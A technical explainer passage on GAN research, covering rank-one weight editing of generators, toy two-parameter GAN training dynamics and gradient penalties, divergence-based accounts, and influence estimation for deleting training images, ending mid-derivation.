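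Suppose a layer has 512 units coming in and 256 going out, and each calculation affects a square of 3 by 3 cells. A key then has 512 numbers and a value has 256 × 9 = 2,304. The weights form a matrix W with 2,304 rows and 512 columns, and

$$v = Wk .$$

This ordinary calculation can also be read as a lookup. In trained generators, similar places in different pictures tend to have similar keys, so the matrix works like a table in which the key for "top of a tower" retrieves the shapes of a dome. Here, a rule is one pair of key and value.

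If all keys had length 1 and were perpendicular to one another, the table could be exact. The matrix would be the sum of the products v_i k_iᵀ, and multiplying it by a key would leave only that key's value. But at most 512 directions can be perpendicular to one another in 512 dimensions, and a generator produces many more keys. Changing the value for one key therefore usually changes the values for others.

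### The smallest change that installs a new pair

Let k\* be the key for a dome and v\* the value for a tree. Collect a large sample of keys as the columns of a matrix K, and the values they should keep as the columns of V. The trained weights W₀ are the best fit to these pairs. The new weights W₁ should solve

$$\min_{W}\; \lVert V - WK \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Wk_* = v_* .$$

This is a constrained least-squares problem. The constraint installs the new pair exactly, and the minimisation keeps the total squared error on the other pairs as small as possible.

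To solve it, introduce a vector Λ of multipliers, one for each entry of v\*. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

$$W_1KK^{\mathsf T} = VK^{\mathsf T} + \Lambda k_*^{\mathsf T}.$$

The old weights solve the same problem without the constraint, so W₀KKᵀ = VKᵀ. Subtracting one equation from the other and writing C for KKᵀ gives

$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}.$$

The added matrix is a column times a row, so all its rows are multiples of one vector, C⁻¹k\*. Such a matrix has rank one. The direction of the change depends only on the key being edited and on the statistics of the other keys. The new value enters only through Λ, which follows from the constraint. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, give it in closed form:

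$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W_0k_*}{k_*^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}k_*} .$$

A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows the effect. Let W₀ be the identity matrix, so that every value equals its key. The sample contains one dome with key (1, 0), nine walls with key (1, 1) and one lamp post with key (0, 1). Adding up the products kkᵀ gives

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 9 \\ 9 & 10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k_* = \tfrac{1}{19}\begin{pmatrix} 10 \\ -9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

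Suppose the dome's value should change from (1, 0) to (1, 2). The difference is (0, 2), and k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* is 10/19, so Λ = (0, 3.8). The new weights are

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & -1.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & -0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The dome now gives (1, 2), as required. A wall gives (1, 1.2) instead of (1, 1), a change of 0.2. The lamp post gives (0, −0.8) instead of (0, 1), a change of 1.8, which is almost as large as the dome's.

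A simpler update would add the difference along the dome's own key and ignore C. It would leave the lamp post alone but move each of the nine walls by 2, for a total squared error of 9 × 2² = 36. The rank-one update moves each wall by only 0.2 but the lamp post by 1.8, for a total of 9 × 0.2² + 1.8² = 3.6. It changes the outputs for common keys less and those for rare keys more. A real layer has hundreds of dimensions, which makes it easier to avoid changing other keys' outputs, but the update has the same bias. Damage to something rare could easily go unnoticed in an average over many pictures.

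Real layers also include nonlinear steps, so the closed form does not apply to them. Bau and colleagues keep the direction C⁻¹k\* and search for Λ by gradient descent. When an edit involves several keys, they allow a few directions instead of one.

### From one pasted example to thousands of churches

To specify an edit, the user copies an object from one generated picture, which supplies the value, and pastes it into another, which supplies the key. The user then marks similar places in a few more pictures to show where the rule should apply, and the program computes the direction of the change from those places. One edit takes about eight seconds on a single graphics processor.

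Bau and colleagues tested two edits to the church generator, from domes to pointed spires and from domes to trees, on 10,000 generated images each. They used a segmentation network to measure how many dome pixels had changed to the new class. They measured unwanted changes by comparing the rest of each image with the original using LPIPS, a distance based on an image classifier's internal features, where 0 means no difference.

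To measure realism, they showed Mechanical Turk workers the same church edited in two ways and asked which looked more real. For each rival method, two workers judged each of 500 pairs, for a total of 1,000 judgements. They did not run this test for trees on towers because those pictures are meant to look unreal.

| Method | Domes to spires: pixels changed | Change elsewhere | Judged more real than the low-rank edit | Domes to trees: pixels changed | Change elsewhere |
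|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank edit of one layer | 92.0% | 0.02 | – | 48.7% | 0.03 |
| One layer, any direction | 80.7% | 0.29 | 38.1% | 41.3% | 0.45 |
| Training all weights further | 41.2% | 0.36 | 27.1% | 10.2% | 0.31 |
| Pasting and blending pixels | 69.6% | 0.08 | 12.2% | 31.2% | 0.09 |
| Unedited image | – | – | 63.8% | – | – |

Restricting the direction did the most to limit unwanted change in the rest of the picture. Without the restriction, the unwanted change at the same layer was more than ten times as large. The extra marked places also helped. When the direction came from a single image, the share of dome pixels that became trees fell from 48.7 to 39.7 per cent.

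The 92 per cent figure for spires is probably too high. According to the paper's appendix, the count includes dome pixels that the network afterwards labels as building or tree, so a dome replaced by a plain roof could count too. The edit also made the images somewhat less realistic, as raters preferred the unedited church in 63.8 per cent of pairs. The test pictures were less varied than the generator's full output because Bau and colleagues used truncation, a common setting that moves each intermediate vector w towards the average, in this case by half.

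A third test used a low-rank edit to replace closed lips with open-mouthed smiles in a face generator. The share of faces that a classifier rated as smiling rose only from 78.4 to 84.4 per cent. Several rival methods produced more smiles but changed much more of the face. When one layer was edited without restricting the direction of the change, 90.9 per cent of faces were rated as smiling, but raters found those pictures more realistic than the low-rank edit's in only 6.8 per cent of pairs.

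### Watermarks and reflected light

The church generator sometimes prints text across its pictures that resembles the watermarks on stock photographs in its training set. In 1,000 images, Bau and colleagues counted 64 watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. They marked the text in ten images and ranked units by how well they matched it. Zeroing the 30 best-matching units removed all the text in the middle but left six watermarks at the bottom. Zeroing 60 units left four watermarks and began to distort the churches.

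A rank-one weight edit left no watermarks in either place, though finding none in 1,000 images is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. The edit's target was a single image that the 30-unit ablation had cleaned successfully, yet the edit outperformed the ablation. This is probably because the watermark corresponds to a combination of activity across many units, each of which also helps to draw churches. A change along one direction can separate the two uses, which zeroing whole units can't do.

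One direction isn't always enough. An edit to remove glasses from faces used three directions and still left the side pieces of some frames and the distortion from the lenses.

The last experiment changed a relation between objects that are far apart in the image. In a Progressive GAN trained on kitchens, adding a window to a wall also adds a reflection to a shiny table. Bau and colleagues generated 15 kitchens twice, once with the window units found by dissection switched on and once with them off, and marked where the reflected light differed. They then searched for a rank-one change to the generator's weights that would swap the bright and dark versions. In the printed examples from the edited generator, adding windows makes the table darker. Bau and colleagues give no success rate over a larger sample.

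### Whether a successful edit finds the old rule

The rule for reflections may not have been stored in layer 6, even though this edit was made there. Bau and colleagues chose layer 6 because, of all the layers they tried, editing it came closest to the desired output. They did not look for the weights that originally produced the reflections. A convolution combines information only from neighbouring cells, so information about a distant window had probably reached the table before layer 6. The edit may have changed only how layer 6 uses that information.

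In principle, an engineer can always correct an earlier layer's error by editing a later layer. Suppose one layer doubles its input and the next triples it, so the output is six times the input. If the output should be twelve times the input, the engineer can double either factor, regardless of which one was wrong. Likewise, an edit to layer 7 might remove doors from church towers even if the misplacement began in layer 3.

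Some edits add behavior for which the generator had no existing rule. Bau and colleagues put hats on horses, although the training photographs contained no horses with hats and the original generator never drew one. Their general advice on choosing a layer also does not depend on any particular rule. They recommend layers where a patch looks much the same rendered alone as in the full picture, because the memory model fits those layers best.

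A follow-up suggests that training all the weights gave poor results because of overfitting, rather than because the edit has to be in the right place. In *Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN*, Wang, Bau and Zhu (2022) asked users to drag parts of a few generated animals into new shapes, such as a cat with curly ears, and adjusted the weights to reproduce the results. To get more training data from these few examples, they combined each new shape with many random colours and textures. Training all the weights then worked about as well as training one layer. This task differs from the earlier one, but at least for new shapes, the same rule can go into one layer or be spread over the whole network.

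Still, a successful edit does reveal something about the layer it changes. Pasting a spire into one church could not have replaced 92 per cent of dome pixels, with so little change elsewhere, unless the layer's input consistently distinguished domes from other things. The edit therefore shows that the layer receives information about where a dome belongs, though other layers may have the same information. How well an edit works also depends on the layer. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) applied rank-one edits to image classifiers that had learned to rely on misleading cues. The results varied greatly by layer and no layer was always best, so they used gradients to estimate where an edit would help most, which need not be where the fault arose.

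Researchers have tested the question more thoroughly in language models. Meng and colleagues used the rank-one update, which they called ROME, to change single facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They also scrambled the subject's name in a prompt and restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. Middle layers mattered most in this tracing test and were also the best places to edit, and Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that facts are stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the tracing and editing results for each of 652 facts in the model GPT-J. At the layer that ROME normally edits, the correlation between tracing and editing success was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in editing success, and including the tracing results raised this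 by only 0.1 percentage points. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that optimised edits to 16 random attention heads, components that pass information between words, often made a model as truthful as edits to the 16 heads that seemed to encode truthfulness. The true location can still matter for erasing a fact. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, trained models so that details about invented people were stored in known weights. Three existing removal methods, including one derived from ROME, targeted those weights barely better than chance, scoring at most 0.515 where chance is 0.5. When an edit was confined to the correct weights, the e-mail addresses it removed were harder to recover by further training.

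Boglioni and colleagues' design would be difficult to copy in a GAN. They could choose which weights each document updated, but a photograph influences the generator only through the discriminator, and its influence is mixed with that of every other photograph.

For the door halfway up the tower, a more practical test is to examine the unedited generator. An experimenter could compare the keys around the door at layer 7 with the keys for correctly placed doors and for plain tower walls. If they resemble the keys for other doors, earlier layers had already put the door there and layer 7 only carried it forward. If they resemble the keys for plain walls, the door must have entered at layer 7 or later.

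## A GAN with two parameters, worked by hand

Experiments on a finished generator cannot show why training produced the units that draw its doors. To find out, we would have to follow two networks as each changes the other, which nobody can do by hand for millions of weights. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) therefore studies a GAN with one adjustable number in each network, and finds that even this GAN fails to settle on the right answer.

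### One number in each network

Every training example is the same point c on a line. The generator ignores its latent vector and always outputs the point θ. The discriminator gives any point x the score ψx, so points further to the right score higher when ψ is positive.

Each discriminator step raises ψc − ψθ, the gap between the real point's score and the generated point's score. Each generator step raises ψθ, the score of its own output. (Mescheder and colleagues pass the scores through the logarithms of the original GAN. Leaving these out gives a linear version with simpler arithmetic.) The slope of ψθ with respect to θ is ψ, and the slope of ψc − ψθ with respect to ψ is c − θ. If both networks take a step of size η at the same moment, the updates are

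$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\psi, \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi + \eta\,(c-\theta).$$

Both parameters remain unchanged only at θ = c and ψ = 0, where the generator reproduces the data and the discriminator gives every point the same score. We set c = 0, since any other value only shifts the solution along the line, and η = 0.1. The generator starts at θ = 1 and the discriminator at ψ = 0.

In the first step, θ stays at 1 because ψ is 0, and ψ falls to −0.1. The discriminator now gives lower scores to points further right, so the second step moves θ left to 0.99 while ψ falls to −0.2. The third step gives θ = 0.97 and ψ = −0.299. So far the generator is moving toward the data.

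The generator reaches the data, at θ = 0, at about step 16, but by then ψ is −1.08. The slope is near its steepest when the generator should stop, so θ continues past 0. ψ starts to rise only then, and it takes another 16 steps to become positive and reverse the generator's direction.

The squared distance from the solution after one step is

$$(\theta+\eta\psi)^2 + (\psi-\eta\theta)^2 = (1+\eta^2)(\theta^2+\psi^2),$$

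because the two cross terms cancel. With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by exactly 1 per cent at every step, wherever the pair is. One full turn takes about 63 steps, after which θ is back on the right at 1.37, further from the data than when training began.

Smaller steps only slow the spiral. With η = 0.01, the squared distance grows by about 6 per cent per turn, compared with 87 per cent before. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the pair moves in a circle and never gets closer to its centre, as Mescheder and colleagues also prove for their version.

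Real GANs usually update the two networks in turn. If the discriminator updates first and the generator then uses the new ψ, the quantity θ² + ψ² − ηθψ stays constant, so the pair moves around an ellipse without spiralling in or out. Mescheder and colleagues also found that the non-saturating generator loss makes the idealised continuous version converge, but extremely slowly.

### The same generator, moved in opposite directions

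At step 11 of the spiral, θ is 0.48 and ψ is −0.94, so the next update moves the generator left to 0.39, towards the data. At step 51, θ is 0.47 and ψ is 1.20, so the next update moves it right to 0.59, away from the data. The data are the same in both cases and the generator is almost the same, so knowing only θ and c is not enough to predict or explain which way the generator moves next.

The missing information is ψ, which depends on every earlier output. Starting from ψ = 0, adding up the updates gives

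$$\psi_n = \eta \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} (c - \theta_i).$$

At step 51, ψ is positive because the generator's output was to the left of the data for so many earlier steps. Outputs that the generator no longer produces are therefore part of the cause of the bad update.

The spiral doesn't come from an error in either network, since each follows the correct slope of its own objective. If ψ stayed at −0.5, θ would move left without end, and if θ stayed at 1, ψ would fall without end. The spiral appears only when both parameters change.

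### A penalty on the discriminator's slope

At θ = c, the discriminator has no reason to change, because c − θ is zero whatever ψ is. A penalty can supply that reason. Subtracting (γ/2)ψ² from the discriminator's objective changes its update to

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \eta\,(c-\theta) - \eta\gamma\psi .$$

The extra term pulls ψ towards zero at every step. The table compares the two runs. Both use η = 0.1, and the second uses γ = 1.

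| Step | θ, no penalty | ψ, no penalty | Squared distance | θ, with penalty | ψ, with penalty | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.1 | 1.010 | 1 | −0.1 | 1.010 |
| 2 | 0.99 | −0.2 | 1.020 | 0.99 | −0.19 | 1.016 |
| 3 | 0.97 | −0.299 | 1.030 | 0.971 | −0.27 | 1.016 |
| 16 | −0.026 | −1.083 | 1.173 | 0.324 | −0.539 | 0.396 |
| 32 | −1.171 | 0.056 | 1.375 | −0.186 | −0.059 | 0.038 |
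| 63 | 1.368 | 0.006 | 1.872 | 0.028 | 0.031 | 0.002 |

With the penalty, the generator still overshoots, but by less each time. To see why, write one step as a matrix acting on the pair (θ, ψ):

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \eta \\ -\eta & 1-\eta\gamma \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{with determinant } 1 - \eta\gamma + \eta^2 .$$

While the pair is rotating, each step multiplies the squared distance by the determinant, on average over a turn. The determinant is 1.01 without the penalty and 0.91 with γ = 1. The pair converges only if γ is larger than η, so with a very weak penalty it would still spiral outwards. At γ = 2 the rotation disappears, which Mescheder and colleagues call critical regularisation. A much stronger penalty slows training. With γ = 10, the remaining distance eventually shrinks by only about 1 per cent a step, because ψ stays so close to zero that the generator barely moves.

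Subtracting (γ/2)θ² from the generator's objective, instead of penalizing the discriminator, also makes training converge. The matrix has the same determinant, the rate of convergence is the same, and θ still ends at c. The success of the discriminator penalty therefore doesn't show that the discriminator caused the spiral. The spiral comes from how the two networks interact, so changing either one can fix it.

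For full-size networks, Mescheder and colleagues define two versions of the penalty. The slope is now a gradient with one entry for each colour value, and the penalty applies to its squared length, averaged over real images in R₁ and over generated images in R₂:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\underset{\text{real } x}{\text{average}}\,\lVert \nabla_x D(x)\rVert^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\underset{\text{generated } x}{\text{average}}\,\lVert \nabla_x D(x)\rVert^2 .$$

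They prove that either one makes training converge if the generator can reproduce the data exactly, the steps are small, and training starts close enough to the solution. They also trained generators on ImageNet and on 1024 by 1024 pixel images of celebrity faces. Training stayed stable with R₁, but without a penalty the generators soon produced images with little variety.

A penalty that pulls the slope towards a value other than zero doesn't have the same effect. WGAN-GP, a popular GAN variant, penalises gradients whose length differs from 1. In the two-parameter GAN, this would keep the generator moving even after it had reached the data, and Mescheder and colleagues show that the method doesn't converge there. They acknowledge that WGAN-GP still works well in practice, so failure on the toy problem doesn't reliably predict failure on photographs.

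Like the point c on the line, photographs probably occupy a very thin part of the space of possible images, since almost every random arrangement of pixels is noise. A generator can leave that thin part in many directions, and nothing forces an unpenalised discriminator to have zero slope in those directions, even when the generator is already perfect. Earlier work had shown that training does converge near the solution when the data fill the space smoothly.

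### If the discriminator were always optimal

The usual explanation of why GANs work, which Goodfellow and colleagues gave in the original 2014 paper, leaves these movements out. It assumes that the discriminator is the best possible one for the current generator.

For a particular image x, the discriminator's output D contributes p_data(x) log D + p_g(x) log(1 − D) to the objective V. The slope of this with respect to D is p_data(x)/D − p_g(x)/(1 − D), which is zero when D equals p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)). Putting this optimal discriminator D\* back into V gives

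$$V(D^*,G) = \int p_{\text{data}} \log \frac{p_{\text{data}}}{p_{\text{data}}+p_g}\,dx + \int p_g \log \frac{p_g}{p_{\text{data}}+p_g}\,dx .$$

Let m be the average of the two distributions, (p_data + p_g)/2. Writing 2m for each denominator takes a log 2 out of each integral, so

$$V(D^*,G) = -\log 4 + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\Vert\, m) + \mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\Vert\, m) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{data}}, p_g).$$

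Here KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A divergence measures how much two distributions differ. It is never negative and is zero only when they are identical. On this account, a generator trained to lower V reduces its JS divergence from the data, and it reaches the lowest possible V only when it reproduces the data distribution exactly.

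Suppose half of the photographs show churches by day and half by night, while 90 per cent of the generated churches are in daylight. If the images don't differ in any other way, JS is 0.10 and V is −1.18. As the share of generated churches in daylight falls to 50 per cent, JS falls to 0 and V falls to −1.39.

*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* still presents this account in 2026, but only for an "idealised setting where the discriminator is optimal". That condition matters in the two-parameter GAN. Two different points never overlap, so JS is log 2, or 0.69, whether the generator is 1 away from the data or 0.001 away. It drops to zero only when θ is exactly c. Its slope is therefore zero wherever θ differs from c, and a generator that followed that slope would never move. The generator in the worked example moved toward the data in its first steps because its discriminator was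 far from optimal.

One response was to choose a better divergence. The Wasserstein GAN uses a distance that shrinks steadily as θ approaches c, which requires limiting how steep the discriminator can be. If ψ has to stay between −1 and 1, the best ψ is −1 when the generator is right of the data and 1 when it is left of them, so ψ has to jump from one to the other when θ crosses c. Mescheder and colleagues show that ψ can't make that jump in time with a fixed number of discriminator steps per generator step, so this version doesn't generally converge either.

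### Generator losses that are not divergences

*GANs beyond divergence minimization* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2018) argues that most generators don't minimise a divergence, even when the discriminator is optimal. A generator step changes only the term that contains generated images, and the usual losses keep falling as the scores of those images rise towards 1. A divergence would have to be smallest at ½, the score at which the discriminator can't tell real images from generated ones. The toy generator has the same defect. Its objective ψθ has no maximum at θ = c, so the generator moves past the data whenever ψ is not zero.

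A generator step changes the generated images but can't change the discriminator's scores for real images, so a discriminator that was optimal before the step is no longer optimal after it. Training the discriminator for longer between generator steps makes it approximately optimal again, but only until the next one.

To test whether a true divergence would work better, Jolicoeur-Martineau trained GANs on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with the standard discriminator loss and many different generator losses. Five of these losses penalise each score's distance from ½, which makes them divergences if the discriminator is optimal. Their FIDs average 63.5, compared with 63.7 for the same five penalties measured from 1, which are not divergences. The ordinary non-saturating loss scored 57.7. The original loss, from which the Jensen–Shannon argument starts, scored 90.5, one of the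 worst results with that discriminator.

Each figure comes from one short training run, so small differences are not meaningful. Still, if generators succeed because they minimise a divergence, it is hard to explain why the two averages are similar. On a simpler problem with points along a spiral, some of the true divergences did clearly worse than the other losses.

The divergence account still correctly describes the ideal solution. But it cannot explain why a particular update moved the generator as it did, because no real update meets its assumption.

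### Stability that exists only in joint training

*Implicit competitive regularization in GANs* (Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar, 2020) attributes the quality of GANs' pictures to the simultaneous training of the two networks rather than to the divergence. Simultaneous training is usually blamed for GANs' instability.

Schäfer and colleagues argue that a discriminator without restrictions could memorise the finite training set, giving those photographs high scores and everything else low ones. Every generator would then look equally bad, however realistic its pictures were. Restricting the discriminator's gradient prevents this, but requires deciding which images count as close together. The usual penalties compare images pixel by pixel. Of the three pairs of pictures they show, the pair with the largest pixel distance differs only by a warp too small to see. They also cite a large comparison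 by Lucic and colleagues, which found no systematic difference in quality between GANs based on different divergences.

They use the name implicit competitive regularization for stable points that appear when both networks train together and vanish when one of them trains alone. Their simplest example has two numbers, with x chosen to lower and y chosen to raise

$$x^2 + 10xy + y^2 .$$

If x stays at 0, y can always raise y² by moving away from 0, so training y alone makes it run off to infinity. Now train both, with a step size of 0.09 for x and 0.01 for y. The updates are

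$$x \leftarrow 0.82x - 0.9y, \qquad y \leftarrow 0.1x + 1.02y .$$

The determinant is 0.82 × 1.02 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.926, so the pair spirals in to (0, 0), even though y = 0 is the worst choice for y when x is 0. Whenever y moves away from 0, the term 10xy causes x to shift in a way that removes y's gain. The result depends on the step sizes. With 0.03 for both, the determinant is 1.086 and the pair drifts away from (0, 0). With 0.01 for x and 0.09 for y, it is 1.246 and the pair moves away quickly.

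In this example, the point is stable only if the second player learns slowly. Schäfer and colleagues take y to be the discriminator and argue that a discriminator learns slowly when the generator's remaining flaws are hard to see. Joint training would then stay near generators that make good pictures and move away from those that make bad ones.

Schäfer and colleagues ran their test on real networks with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a GAN for 9,000 steps, until its digits looked good, and then continued in two ways. When both networks kept training, the losses stayed roughly stable. When they froze the generator and trained only the discriminator, the discriminator's loss soon fell almost to zero. So the discriminator could have distinguished generated digits from real ones all along, but the generator's changes had prevented it. When they then trained the generator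 against this improved discriminator, the discriminator's loss rose rapidly, which suggests that its advantage was fragile.

This is good evidence that ordinary training never reaches the discriminator that the divergence account describes. It also means that a discriminator trained afterwards doesn't reliably show which defects the discriminators in the original run could detect.

The further claim, that joint training favours good-looking images, has weaker support. It depends on the hypothesis that discriminators learn to detect obvious flaws faster than subtle ones. To check this, Schäfer and colleagues froze CIFAR-10 generators at different stages of training and trained a new discriminator against each. All the discriminators became nearly perfect, but they took longer against the better generators. The researchers measured quality by inception score, which is higher for images that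 a classifier labels confidently and that cover many classes. The test therefore used neural networks to measure both image quality and ease of detection. Schäfer and colleagues say that a thorough test is beyond the scope of their paper.

They also tried to strengthen the effect with competitive gradient descent, in which each network's update takes into account how the other is about to move. On CIFAR-10, a Wasserstein GAN trained this way without any penalty had an inception score about 10 per cent higher than WGAN-GP with Adam, the usual training method. The improvement fits their explanation, but a better training method could raise the score for other reasons. Two versions trained this way with the original GAN loss still failed to converge.

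### Where real GANs settle

A Nash equilibrium is a state in which neither network could do better by changing alone. The divergence account treats it as the goal of training, while Schäfer and colleagues expect to find good generators away from it. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) measured where good generators are found.

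Berard and colleagues trained GANs on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 and on a simple artificial distribution, took the weights with the best performance, and examined how the updates behave near that point. They used the same calculation as above, with a larger matrix. The matrix's eigenvalues, which are complex numbers, show how much the updates pull the weights towards the point and how much they rotate them around it. The two-parameter GAN without a penalty has rotation and no pull. All of the trained GANs had substantial rotation, and those trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also had a pull towards the point. So the circling in the two-parameter example is not just a result of its simplicity.

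Most of the end points were stable, but none was a Nash equilibrium, because the generator was always at a saddle point of its own loss, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. If the discriminator had been frozen, the generator could have lowered its loss by moving in one of the falling directions. It stayed because the discriminator changed as soon as the generator moved. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a saddle that rotates quickly enough to keep the ball from rolling off.

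However, a few of the end points were not stable, and their generators still performed about as well as the others. Berard and colleagues also computed only the largest eigenvalues of each network's loss, but one clearly negative eigenvalue is enough to rule out a Nash equilibrium.

These results limit what we can learn from the last discriminator of a training run. The finished generator is not the best response to that discriminator, so we can't explain the generator's features as whatever the discriminator scored most highly. The explanation has to include how the discriminator would have responded if the generator had changed.

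### How much modern training has solved

GANs have become easier to train since then. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, dispute the common belief that they are difficult at all. Their system, R3GAN, applies both R₁ and R₂ and uses a loss from Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, which scores each generated image relative to a real one:

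$$\underset{z,\,x}{\text{average}}\; f\bigl(D(G(z)) - D(x)\bigr).$$

In their sign convention, the generator lowers this quantity and the discriminator raises it, with f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)). Comparing the two scores changes nothing in the linear two-parameter GAN, because ψc − ψθ is already a difference. Huang and colleagues prove that the relativistic loss alone can fail to converge on data concentrated near a point, and that adding either penalty restores convergence near the solution.

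However, training doesn't begin near the solution. On StackedMNIST, a test set with 1,000 combinations of digits, training with R₁ alone diverged early with both the ordinary loss and the relativistic one. For the relativistic loss, no penalty strength between 0.1 and 100 helped. With R₁ and R₂ together, both losses trained stably, although the ordinary one left out 307 of the combinations. R₁ alone probably fails because early generated images look nothing like real ones, so a penalty on real images has little effect on the discriminator's slope at the generated ones. In the failed runs, that slope exploded. The two-parameter GAN can't show this difference between real and generated images, because its discriminator has the same slope everywhere.

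On faces of 256 by 256 pixels, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. Most of that gain seems to come from the network design. In shorter runs, a StyleGAN2 stripped of its special features had an FID of 12.46. The new loss lowered it to 11.65, and modern layers then lowered it to 7.05. The stripped version also trained stably with R₁ alone, so whether one penalty is enough depends on the networks and the data. Huang and colleagues argue that stability allowed them to change the design so freely, which is plausible but hard to measure.

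R3GAN is also evidence against part of Schäfer and colleagues' argument. They blamed the limited success of gradient penalties on the poor match between pixel distance and human vision. R₁ and R₂ measure gradients using pixel distance and work well here, so the mismatch, though real, is evidently not a serious obstacle to stable training.

Other researchers have begun to rely on this stability. In 2025, *Beyond Data Scarcity* reported using R3GAN to generate embryo images from a small medical dataset. But Huang and colleagues had not tested R3GAN on ImageNet above 64 by 64 pixels or on generating images from text, and their proof, like the earlier one, covers only the neighbourhood of a solution. The two networks can still co-adapt harmfully, as they did in 2026 when image quality slowly declined during ROAD's training.

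Even where training is stable, the generator's next step depends on the discriminator. In the penalised two-parameter GAN, the update to θ is still ηψ, but the influence of earlier outputs on ψ fades, whereas without the penalty they all influence it equally. With η = 0.1 and γ = 1, each step keeps 90 per cent of the previous ψ, so an output from ten steps ago has 35 per cent of the influence of the latest one, and an output from fifty steps ago has less than 1 per cent.

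The toy GAN also has only one solution, so two stable runs must end with the same θ. A full-size generator has many solutions, because different settings of its weights can produce the same distribution of images. Two training runs can therefore still end with different weights, even if both converge perfectly.

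## Removing one training image

To measure the effect of one training image, a researcher can delete it and retrain the network, but has to keep everything else the same, including the starting weights, the order of the other images and the latent vectors drawn at each step. Testing every image in a collection of 50,000 this way would take 50,000 further training runs. *Influence Estimation for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Terashita, Ohashi and colleagues, 2021) estimated the results of such runs from the original run alone. *Data Cleansing for GANs* (Terashita, Ohashi and Hara, 2025) added a second estimator, error bounds and a test on StyleGAN.

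### Deletion with only one network

Influence estimation is simplest in supervised learning, where one model learns from labelled examples and each example has its own loss. Training looks for the weights w that minimise the average loss over N examples. Leaving out example j shifts that minimum. The influence function, which Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017, estimates the shift as

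$$\Delta w \approx \frac{1}{N}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_j .$$

Here ∇ℓ_j is the gradient of the loss on example j, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Removing the example moves the minimum less when the loss curves more sharply.

Suppose the model is a single number w, the loss on example x is ½(w − x)², and the examples are 0, 0, 0 and 4. The best w is their mean, 1. For the example 4, the gradient is 1 − 4 = −3 and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing this example will shift w by −3/4, or −0.75. The real shift is −1, since the mean of the remaining examples is 0. With ninety-nine zeros and one 4, the predicted shift is −0.0396 and the real shift is −0.04, so the error hardly matters in a large collection.

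The formula applies only if training has reached a minimum. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara avoided this condition in 2019 by following the difference between the two runs step by step:

$$\Delta w_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,\Delta w_t + \frac{\eta}{B}\,\nabla\ell_j .$$

The last term appears only in steps whose batch of B examples includes example j. In those steps, the original run makes a small correction that the run without example j does not make. The first term carries earlier differences forward.

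### Two assumptions that fail in a GAN

Both methods assume that an example acts directly on the weights of interest, whereas photographs reach the generator only through the discriminator.

Both methods also evaluate a training example by its effect on the loss, which assumes that a lower loss means a better model. A GAN's loss depends on the discriminator as well as the generator. When Schäfer and colleagues trained only the discriminator, the loss changed greatly but the generated digits stayed the same.

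Terashita and colleagues therefore replace the loss with a measure E of the generated images. They use FID, the inception score or, for simple numerical data, the average log-likelihood, which is higher when real data are probable under the generator's distribution. All three have gradients with respect to the generator's weights θ, so a small change in those weights gives

$$\Delta E \approx \nabla_\theta E \cdot \Delta\theta .$$

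A training image counts as harmful if deleting it would improve E. The remaining step is to find Δθ, the change that the deletion causes in the generator.

### How a deletion reaches the generator

Let θ be the generator's weights and ψ the discriminator's. The generator's steps lower the objective V and the discriminator's steps raise it. A counterfactual run uses the same starting weights and random draws but leaves out photograph j. Let Δθ and Δψ be the counterfactual run's weights minus the original run's. Both are zero at the start.

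Subtracting one run's updates from the other's leaves differences between gradients at slightly different weights. A first-order approximation replaces each by a matrix of second derivatives times the difference in weights:

$$\Delta\theta_{t+1} \approx \Delta\theta_t - \eta\,\bigl(H_\theta\,\Delta\theta_t + J\,\Delta\psi_t\bigr),$$

$$\Delta\psi_{t+1} \approx \Delta\psi_t + \eta\,\bigl(H_\psi\,\Delta\psi_t + J^{\mathsf T}\Delta\theta_t\bigr) - \frac{\eta}{N}\,\nabla_\psi \log D(x_j).$$

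The matrices H_θ and H_ψ play the role H did before, one for each network. The last term accounts for the missing photograph and appears only in the discriminator's equation.

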